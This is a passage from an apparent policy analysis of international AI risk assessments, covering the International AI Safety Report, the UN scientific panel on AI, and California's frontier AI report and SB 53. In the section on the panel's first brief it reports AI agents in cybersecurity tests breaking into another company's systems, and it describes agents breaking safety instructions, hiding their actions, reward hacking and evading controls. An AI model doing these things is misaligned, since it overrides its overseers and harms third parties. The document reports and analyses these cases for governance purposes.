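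The Kenyan launch led to a long article in The Standard, *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. It explained to general readers why both early and late regulation carry risks, and reported the finding that fewer than 10 percent of people in much of Africa use AI. The article mentioned no decision by the Kenyan government, but the launch brought the findings to people whom the summits had not reached and who would probably never read the report itself.

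### The United States withdraws its support

The United States had a nominee from its Department of Commerce on the panel in 2024, and still had one in July 2025. The February 2026 edition lists 29 countries on the panel, and the United States is not one of them. Bengio confirmed at the launch that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The government gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist who asked for one.

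One possible reason is that the administration was leaving international bodies in general, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. But the United States still endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration later in February. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI.

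The report's content may have been the problem. At the Paris summit a year earlier, the American delegation had objected to references to existential risk from AI and to a role for the UN, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. The report's section on losing control of AI systems would have drawn the first objection.

A third possibility is that the US government prefers to make its own assessments. In the autumn of 2026, France tried to get the G7 countries to set up a group to test advanced models and share information on risks. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, citing Politico Europe, reports that France's digital minister told the French Senate that the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. An American official complained of vagueness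 and bureaucracy. This explanation fits the pattern best, but what the US did in the autumn is weak evidence about a decision made before February.

The refusal did not delay the report, because publication did not require American consent. It is unclear how much support the report lost, since governments had never promised much, which made their support easy to withdraw. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote of the "backing of 30 countries", but each edition has carried a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

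Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the officials in Washington have the most power over them, but those officials now have no panel member whose job is to bring them the findings. Academics and civil society groups in the United States, many of whom helped to write the report, can still present the findings to the administration, though it has declined to support the report.

### What governments did with it

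The full report had little visible effect at the Paris summit, its first real test. Ali Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, said in *2025 AI Safety Report* that the report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris and that this "didn't happen". The European Policy Centre noted that the summit's final declaration contained no substantial commitments on AI safety, even though the report had just come out. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says the declaration contained a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, more attention to AI's environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

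Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued in a Taipei Times opinion article (2025) that the summit should at least have addressed the report's security concerns. Britain, which sponsored the report, was also dissatisfied with the outcome and refused to sign the declaration, partly because it thought the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance. This suggests that sponsoring an assessment gives a government little control over how others respond to it.

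Politics explains the declaration better than the report's late publication does. The French hosts wanted to talk about access, jobs and the environment, and the Americans did not want existential risk in the text. Late publication can explain only part of the outcome, because the interim report had been available for nine months and any delegation could have raised its findings.

*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, takes a more favourable view of the summit series. One aim at Bletchley was to strengthen the science of frontier AI risk and build consensus, and RUSI considers this achieved because the summit set up the panel behind the International AI Safety Report. That fairly describes what governments created, but it is not evidence that any of them made a decision because of the report.

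In Delhi, the mismatch between the report and the summit was wider. The 2026 edition had narrowed its scope to frontier risks, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. This made sense, because a narrower report can go deeper and the UN panel would cover the rest. But the summit, as Brookings describes it, had shifted its focus from safety towards the spread of AI and its contribution to development. A delegate who had come to discuss access to AI in poorer countries would therefore find less in the report that was relevant to her.

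In one of the report's forewords, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. In another, his British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, reaffirmed his government's commitment to institutions such as AISI. Both ministers used the report to support positions their governments already held, which comes closest to symbolic use. This did no harm, and may have helped the report by giving two governments a reason to promote it.

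The clearest signs of the International AI Safety Report's influence are conceptual, and most involve the evidence dilemma, the problem of having to act before the evidence is in. The California report and Google DeepMind both took it up. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI described much the same problem, warning in a press release that governments which wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The UN example is weaker evidence of influence because Bengio also co-chairs that panel, which may have got the idea from him rather than from new people finding the report persuasive.

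The report may also have reached governments through a discussion among digital ministers. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* summarises the session, which began with scientific assessment and went on to how to turn it into policy and what tools officials need for testing AI. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser on the report, and Singapore's minister Josephine Teo took part. Ministers who ask how to turn an assessment into policy have at least accepted that it should inform policy, but it is unknown whether the report changed what any of them did afterwards.

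The report's influence on developers is even harder to assess. The 2026 edition reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that several strengthened the safeguards on new models. The companies acted on their own tests and the report then described what they had done, so these changes aren't evidence that the report influenced them.

None of these examples amounts to instrumental use. The organisers describe the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) as "informing evidence-based decisions across research and policy communities", but their description gives no example of such a decision. Evidence of one may well exist in ministries' files. Until somebody produces it, the report's only demonstrated effect is on how some people describe the problem of regulating AI.

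Its writers seem to have expected something like this. Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, told China Daily that a priority for policymakers was to better understand the "potentially quite wild situation that we're in". Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview given at the 2026 launch, that he did not expect the Delhi summit to produce treaties, but thought such events helped countries coordinate informally. Both were hoping for conceptual use, so judging the report only by the laws it has produced would hold it to a standard they did not set, though the standard they did set is very hard to fail.

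### Dependence on one host

Britain commissioned the report, provides the secretariat and owns the copyright. If a future British government lost interest, the other countries would have to find staff and money quickly or let the series lapse. The US Office of Technology Assessment also depended on a single patron, which shut it down.

The more immediate worry is British influence over the report. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the changes, so a civil servant there could soften a criticism of British policy without the panel noticing. The rules guard against this by giving the chair the final say. Bengio wrote in the interim report that Britain's agreement to the writers' complete independence had been important to him. There is no sign that Britain broke that agreement.

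Suspicion of British government influence can still do damage. Between the first and second editions, the host body changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and the second edition dropped bias, privacy and copyright but kept cyberattacks and biological weapons. A reader inclined to distrust the UK government could connect the two changes. Bengio says the scope was narrowed after extensive consultation, to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. This is plausible because the UN panel covers human rights and the environment. A public record of comments and replies, like the IPCC's, would be the best way to settle such doubts.

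Having one host has some advantages. Getting thirty governments to agree on a budget and a headquarters would have taken far longer than the six months the interim report needed. The American withdrawal did not delay publication, though it might have paralysed a body with shared funding and control.

The work has also become somewhat less dependent on the British government. The interim report named one person from Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, alongside the UK secretariat. The 2026 edition lists five people from Mila and nine from AISI, and the report now has its own website instead of a page on the British government's. But Bengio, the report's chair, founded Mila and is its scientific adviser, so the change also gives his own institution a larger part in the work.

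### A chair with several roles

Bengio is a professor in Montreal and the co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he set up to develop safer kinds of AI. He has been a member of the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board, and in 2026 he became co-chair of the UN panel. He has warned publicly for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, dismisses such warnings.

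These commitments matter more here than they would at the IPCC. A chair who chooses the writers and settles the wording can shape a report considerably even if he tries to be fair, for example because he finds the alarming studies more convincing. A government that dislikes the findings can cite his campaigning instead of addressing the evidence. LawZero also has an interest in the subject, since its case for support is stronger if readers believe that current safeguards are inadequate.

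The text gives some reason to think that Bengio has limited the influence of his own views. The interim report states that researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and that some experts consider a slowdown in progress by far the most likely outcome. A campaigner writing alone would probably have left out the second point. The writers and advisers include well-known sceptics of catastrophic risk, who could resign or object publicly if he overrode them. In the Transformer interview, he gave his views on an international agreement as a researcher, not as chair.

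Still, most readers will not keep track of which role Bengio is speaking in. When the UN panel released its preliminary report, he warned in the press release that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a defensible description of the evidence, and it is also the argument he makes as a campaigner. One of Seoighe's two formal objections to the interim report concerned its negative tone. Such an objection is to be expected if the chair's outlook coloured the writing, but an objection from one member of a panel of 32 doesn't show that it did.

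His fame is also one reason ministers and journalists pay attention, and a chair with no public views might have been easier to ignore. The larger risk in his holding several posts is that an official who hears the same warning from the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel may take the second as independent confirmation of the first, even though he helped to lead both. The UN panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist and not an AI researcher, which reduces this risk somewhat.

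## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a mandate from the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, whereas the International AI Safety Report began with about thirty countries at a British summit. Governments appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 but do not approve what they write. In 2024, while diplomats were still negotiating the plan for the panel, a group of researchers advised the UN to let governments help write the text.

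### Advice to produce two reports

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and AI governance researchers at Oxford held a workshop on who should assess AI risks for the world. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on the workshop to argue that no single body could do this alone. A report needs the backing of many countries to carry political weight, but each added country slows the work. A rigorous report relies mainly on peer-reviewed research, but much of the newest information about frontier models is in company files.

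Choosing a subject for the report was just as awkward. A report on advanced AI alone would frustrate governments that worry more about missing out on the technology; the paper gives China and France as examples. A broader report would give governments more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted two reports. Scientists and member states would write the UN report together, much as they do for the IPCC, over a cycle of several years, and it would cover both benefits and risks. They thought officials who had helped negotiate the text would be more willing to act on it. Meanwhile, independent scientists would publish a report on advanced AI at least once a year. This would continue the British-led report under a permanent host.

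They found no ideal host for this second report. The network of government AI safety institutes knew the technology but represented few countries, most of them wealthy. The OECD had long experience with yearly expert reports but probably could not include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was less politically contentious but had less reliable funding.

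Pouget and colleagues also warned against a compromise, a purely scientific process inside the UN, which might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The UN already has a somewhat similar body, a committee on radiation whose reports governments review but do not approve. They thought it worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economics. They conceded that if the world could have only one process, a scientific report led by the UN was probably the most viable.

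### What the General Assembly set up

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital policy, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI. Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss what to do about AI. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. They write policy-neutral annual reports and shorter thematic briefs, which do not cover military uses of AI. UN officials provide the secretariat but do not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings, according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

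| | UN report proposed by Pouget and colleagues | Separate report they proposed | UN panel as created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Scientists together with member states | Independent scientists | 40 independent experts |
| What governments do | Help to draft and approve it | At most, endorse the questions | Appoint the experts |
| Subject | A wide range of risks and benefits | Risks from advanced AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
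| How often | Every few years | At least yearly | Yearly, with briefs in between |

The UN combined the broad subject of the first proposal with the independence and pace of the second, which is close to the halfway design the paper had warned against. As a result, the world now has two yearly assessments in which scientists control the text, but no AI assessment that governments have negotiated together. Bengio chairs one of the two and co-chairs the other.

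### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. UN Secretary-General António Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 of them.

The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, so 72 member states did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter.

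The United States asked for the recorded vote. It objected that the panel overreached the UN's mandate, according to the summary in UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel had not yet met, so the objection was to the UN doing the work at all, rather than to any findings. By contrast, the United States had already commented on drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report when it declined to back the report.

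The vote also shows an advantage of leaving governments out of the writing. At the IPCC, a few countries can hold up a sentence by withholding consensus. In the General Assembly, the United States could vote against the appointments but could not stop them, and the members will serve until February 2029 even if the United States objects to their work.

### The preliminary report

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty people from 37 countries had to agree on it, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

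The report covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the more specific findings. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. The panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users.

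The panel led its report with the failure of safeguards, which kept risk in the main message. Pouget and colleagues had feared that a broad UN report might dilute the content on risk, and one chapter out of seven may still cover it in less depth than officials need.

Guterres opened the launch and told governments "do not wait". He left before the co-chairs presented the findings, out of respect for the panel's independence. A journalist from Al Jazeera then asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Ressa said that avoiding them made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the automatic United Nations transcript. In practice, the scientists described the danger and the Secretary-General told governments to act on it.

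This arrangement may protect the scientists, but it also ties their report to the Secretary-General's political programme. He proposed the members, and his technology envoy coordinates their secretariat. Within a week of the launch, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published a Tech Policy Press article whose title said the report "does not establish its independence". The rule against UN review does offer protection, but readers have to trust that everyone follows it.

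### What states did with it in Geneva

The UN invited all 193 member states to the dialogue of 6 and 7 July, where the co-chairs presented the report to the full meeting. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. The panel therefore reached many governments that the International AI Safety Report had not involved.

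Consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack skills and computing power. Most other groups put safety first. The European Commission's representative said a credible, independent scientific baseline was needed. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who stressed adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

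Two weeks later Tanner and colleagues held a discussion under rules that kept speakers anonymous. Several participants thought the panel's report had given the UN an account of the problem that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the talks in Geneva abstract. If the first group is right, this was conceptual use, because the report widened what UN members were discussing. The evidence is the impressions of a few unnamed people who follow the subject closely, none of whom pointed to a government decision made because of the report.

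Some participants also saw international forums converging on the same list of risks, and partly credited the UN report and the International AI Safety Report. But Bengio helped lead both reports, so some agreement between them was likely from the start.

### A brief on one incident

In July the panel was planning briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work. But its first brief, published on 21 September, covered a more urgent incident from that summer, in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders gathering in New York for the General Assembly could have it.

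The panel used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Researchers had long warned that this could happen when a system had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to do so. Bengio said in the press release that all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

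The panel offered two explanations of what had gone wrong. The first is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. If that were the whole problem, companies could fix it by building better barriers around their tests. The second, more serious explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. For instance, an agent may learn to earn a high score without doing the task its trainers intended, which researchers call reward hacking, or to interfere with the scoring itself. If this explanation is right, better barriers would help for a while, but a more capable agent might understand them and plan around them.

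For this reason the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents. It also noted that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Its paper, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers but makes no recommendations.

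Guterres issued a strong statement of support the same day and encouraged experts from AI developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel, dpa-AFX reported. He had recommended the panel's members, so his endorsement is little evidence of whether governments were persuaded.

### What publishing fast gained and cost

Pouget and colleagues expected a UN process to be slow, but the panel moved quickly by leaving out the governments whose involvement causes most of the delay. Its brief came out about two months after the breach, while leaders were still thinking about it. Months of review would have made the brief safer, but it would then have missed the week when most heads of government were in one city.

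The panel could work this fast because it relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, an outside investigation by the research group METR and earlier studies, and did no investigating of its own. If those sources left something out, the brief probably did too. The panel has promised to post corrected versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, so readers can see what has changed. That is a good safeguard for researchers, but a minister who read the first version in September is unlikely to check for a second.

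The press release prints the closing sentence of a quotation from panel member Qinghua Lu twice, a small sign of haste. The sentence, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", also reads like a recommendation, although the panel makes none.

The larger problem was how the press release and news coverage presented the brief. The press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but also that the brief did not predict a severe loss of control. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) put the first statement in its headline and left out the second. The UN's own news service ran the story as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which Global Issues reposted, although the panel had taken care not to call for anything. More editing of the brief would not have prevented this, because the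 striking phrase was in the press release, which was written to attract attention.

The panel was probably right to publish in September, because the facts of the breach were already public and a mistake in retelling them would be easy to correct. The case for publishing quickly is weaker for the claim about training methods, which matters most for policy and which developers have the most reason to dispute. If the panel later has to soften that claim, its opponents will have an easy argument against the next brief.

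### The declaration published the same day

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also published a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland. News reports gave the number of countries as 22.

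They asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent evaluators with enough access. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. All of this goes further than the panel's mandate allows.

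The leaders' declaration was probably not a response to the brief, although both texts deal with AI systems that got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access, both appeared in the same city on the same day, and Guterres praised them together. The declaration mentions neither the panel nor the brief, and refers only to what "we have seen" recently and to warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Twenty-two leaders' offices could hardly have agreed on a text in the hours after the brief came out, so they must have settled most of the wording earlier. Stubb and Støre cited the Hugging Face attack itself when they made their case, according to DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview with Politico.

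The panel and the leaders were most likely reacting to the same event. Someone in Helsinki or Oslo may have seen a draft of the brief, or may have had the July report in mind, but there is no public evidence of either. The declaration therefore shows that a policy window had opened, but not that the panel opened it or that its findings shaped the result.

### From New York to Barbados

By November the declaration had the support of 32 states and the European Commission. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said 135 leaders had raised AI during the Assembly's high-level week that year, compared with three in 2017. He was speaking before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that he expected about 150 participants, including members of the scientific panel,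 Chinese experts and a senior American diplomat. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome.

At the summit, Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries to put these measures into practice. Gill had explained that countries would use it to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

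Guterres ended the day with a weaker call, asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks on Global AI Safety Framework*. His own one-year deadline may still stand, but a government that would rather do nothing could begin discussions much more easily than it could meet that deadline. He was due to leave office at the end of December. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* says that he would advise his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI, but his successor does not have to follow that advice.

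The panel's influence on this proposal is hard to separate from that of other events that autumn. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres cited recent outages, cyberattacks and AI developers' warnings in his opening speech. The panel's findings supported the same conclusion, but he had been urging governments to act since at least July. Gill said before the summit that the world was in a good position analytically and that action now had to catch up. If he was right, more or better assessments would have made little difference in Barbados.

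### A mandate without the United States

The panel can still speak despite American opposition, but that opposition limits what it can learn. Its members can read published studies and whatever companies choose to disclose. The US government can see more. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release, and a classified process for deciding which models the arrangement covers. A supportive administration could pass some of what it learned to the panel. Pouget and colleagues had proposed that trusted intermediaries collect company data for assessors, but the General Assembly's mandate does not require any developer to cooperate with one.

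The opposition also affects what other governments are willing to attempt through the UN. Even Stubb and Støre, who both support international oversight of AI, treated the UN's involvement as a possible obstacle. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a UN agency like the one for atomic energy, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea because of the UN label. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take it up because they were more focused.

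Countries outside the United States have some power over American AI developers because they are customers. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the principles of a separate Paris declaration on AI security before entering a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. A government that wanted to impose such conditions could use the panel's reports to justify them and would not need American consent.

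The mandate is probably most useful to countries with no AI institute of their own. Gill noted that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to digital incidents, while low-income countries have six. For a ministry in a low-income country, a free assessment by scientists from every region may be the best advice available. Developers could also do without these countries' markets more easily than others.

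A more immediate problem is that the panel's members have a three-year term, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel will have no meeting to write for during the rest of its term.

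## The California frontier AI report and the law that followed

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had a more certain audience than the UN panel's work has. Governor Gavin Newsom asked the academics who wrote it for advice on 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed a bill to regulate frontier AI, and he told the legislature that he still wanted to find a way to regulate it. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Few AI assessments have been so closely tied to a law. But Newsom may have wanted a milder bill all along, and the report may only have given him a respectable reason to sign one.

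### A veto and a request

The vetoed bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee developers. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Pluribus News reports that both sides lobbied intensely before the governor decided.

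Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

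The same day, he enlisted three people to help develop such rules, as the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. About twenty scholars, most of them from the same three institutions, helped them write the report.

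The draft report appeared on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version of 17 June more strongly criticised thresholds based only on computing power, discussed whistleblowers who are not employees, and acknowledged that companies might challenge compulsory disclosure as a violation of free speech. It also included new evidence, such as the extra safeguards Anthropic had added to a new model since the draft.

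The report summarises the comments without identifying who sent them, so an outsider cannot tell which changes a company asked for. The IPCC is more open about this.

### Principles without a bill

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the California report makes policy recommendations. Four of its eight principles are about how to make policy, for example by weighing benefits against risks and using many kinds of evidence. The other four cover specific tools: public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, a system for reporting incidents, and carefully chosen thresholds for deciding which developers a rule covers. But the report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation".

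This let the group give advice without reopening the fight over SB 1047, but a general principle fits both strong and weak laws. A legislature that wants more third-party evaluation could order annual audits, protect outside researchers from lawsuits, or merely ask companies whether they had hired an outside evaluator, and each would be consistent with the report.

Most of the report's account of what AI can do comes from the International AI Safety Report and developers' test results. It relies unusually heavily on the history of other industries. Frontier AI has caused few large, measurable harms, so the group argued that policymakers should also draw on simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with the past.

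The report concludes from the histories of the tobacco and energy industries that governments should make companies disclose what they know and have someone independent check it. Tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful while publicly stressing that the science was uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. Much of what the companies knew came out through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them at least $200 billion over 25 years. Similarly, in the energy industry, ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative.

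The group uses the early internet to show that a policy window can close. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other, and researchers were already warning about weak security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network but compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The weaknesses persisted as the internet became commercial, and by then they were much harder to remove.

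Some commenters objected that AI companies publish safety reports and invite outside testers, which tobacco companies never did. The report says it does not mean to equate the two industries' motives. Its choice of cases is a bigger weakness. It covers tobacco, energy and the internet, where governments acted too late or too weakly, and more briefly pesticides, building codes and seat belts, where regulation worked. It includes no case in which an early rule did lasting damage, which is what opponents of SB 1047 feared. The history therefore supports disclosure reasonably well, but it would be a poor basis for something like a ban.

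### What the law adopted and what it dropped

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, began on 7 January 2025 as a placeholder. It stated only an intention to pass legislation on frontier models that might include the working group's findings. By February it was mainly a bill to protect whistleblowers. By 8 July, three weeks after the final report, it also required developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. An Assembly committee strengthened it later that month, but further amendments weakened it. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8.

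Readers can follow each recommendation through the drafting in the committee's July and September analyses. The July column includes the committee's amendments.

| Subject | The report's advice | The bill in July 2025 | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose safety and security practices, pre-release tests, data sources and how people use the models | Publish a safety protocol, risk assessments and details of outside testers' access | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
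| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Within 15 days, including any theft of a model | Within 15 days, in most cases only if somebody suffers harm |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors | Special protection only for employees who work on safety risks |
| Third-party assessment | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Annual audits from 2030 | Disclose any use of outside assessors |
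| Thresholds | Don't rely on computing power alone or on generic measures of company size | 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in revenue | 10²⁶ calculations, and $500 million in revenue for most duties |

The law follows the report fairly closely on transparency. The report cites an index of 14 major developers, which disclosed on average 31 percent of the information the index looks for about how they reduce risks. Large developers must now explain how they reduce risks in a public framework. METR points out that the framework is legally binding, so a company that breaks its own promises can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. However, the law sets no standard for what a company must promise. It also leaves out how models affect people after release, the subject on which developers scored worst, at 15 percent.

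The report also raised concerns about models that companies use internally before anyone outside sees them. The July bill would have made developers publish their assessments of this risk. Under the law, they instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

The incident-reporting rules narrowed between the July bill and the law, a change the report only partly supports. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and nobody was hurt, the July bill would have given the developer 15 days to tell the state, but the law doesn't require the developer to report it. The report advised starting with a narrow definition so that trivial reports would not bury the important ones. But it also called the security of model weights a clear priority, and the theft of a frontier model is not trivial.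 The law does cover one kind of incident before any harm occurs, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The report had the least influence on the whistleblower clauses, because Wiener's bill contained them before the group had published even a draft. The report noted that a company can endanger people by ignoring its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 solves this by making the published framework binding, so ignoring it is a violation that any employee in California can report. But only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks have special protection if they warn of a catastrophic danger that violates no rule. This excludes contractors and engineers on other teams.

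The law falls furthest short of the report on third-party assessment. The report calls such assessment essential because outsiders are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and have no commercial reason to play down a problem. It also describes how developers' terms of service can stop researchers from testing models for safety. It supports a "safe harbor" for researchers who do this testing in the public interest, but the law does not include one.

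In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), added annual audits and credited the idea to the report. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, and would have checked whether a company followed its own protocol, not whether its models were safe. By September lawmakers had removed them. The committee's September analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), lists the audits first among the provisions cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The group had summed up its approach as "trust but verify", but the law relies much more on trust than on verification.

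### Whether the report changed the decision

Official statements give the report much credit. The law's opening findings mention the working group, and Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report a "roadmap" and said the law "builds on" it. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar were more measured. Their joint statement, published by the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

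Such statements are weak evidence, because a governor using the report as political cover would say the same things. Even the committee's staff, who had less reason to flatter anyone, wrote in both July and September that the bill "seeks to implement" the report's recommendations, although the audits were removed from the bill between those dates.

The drafts are better evidence, and two passages in the July bill follow the report too closely for coincidence. The report lists three practical questions about any threshold: how early a developer can know that a rule covers it, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The bill let the state's attorney general revise the definition of a large developer and required him to consider the same three questions. The report also recommended telling the public how much time outside testers had with a model, whether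 they were independent, and what the developer had forbidden them to say. The bill called for developers to disclose nearly the same information.

This is instrumental use by Wiener and the people who helped him draft the bill, but neither passage survived intact. The Department of Technology replaced the attorney general, and it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The list of details about outside testers was cut to one item, the extent of their involvement. The provisions most recognisably drawn from the report were thus among the easiest to bargain away.

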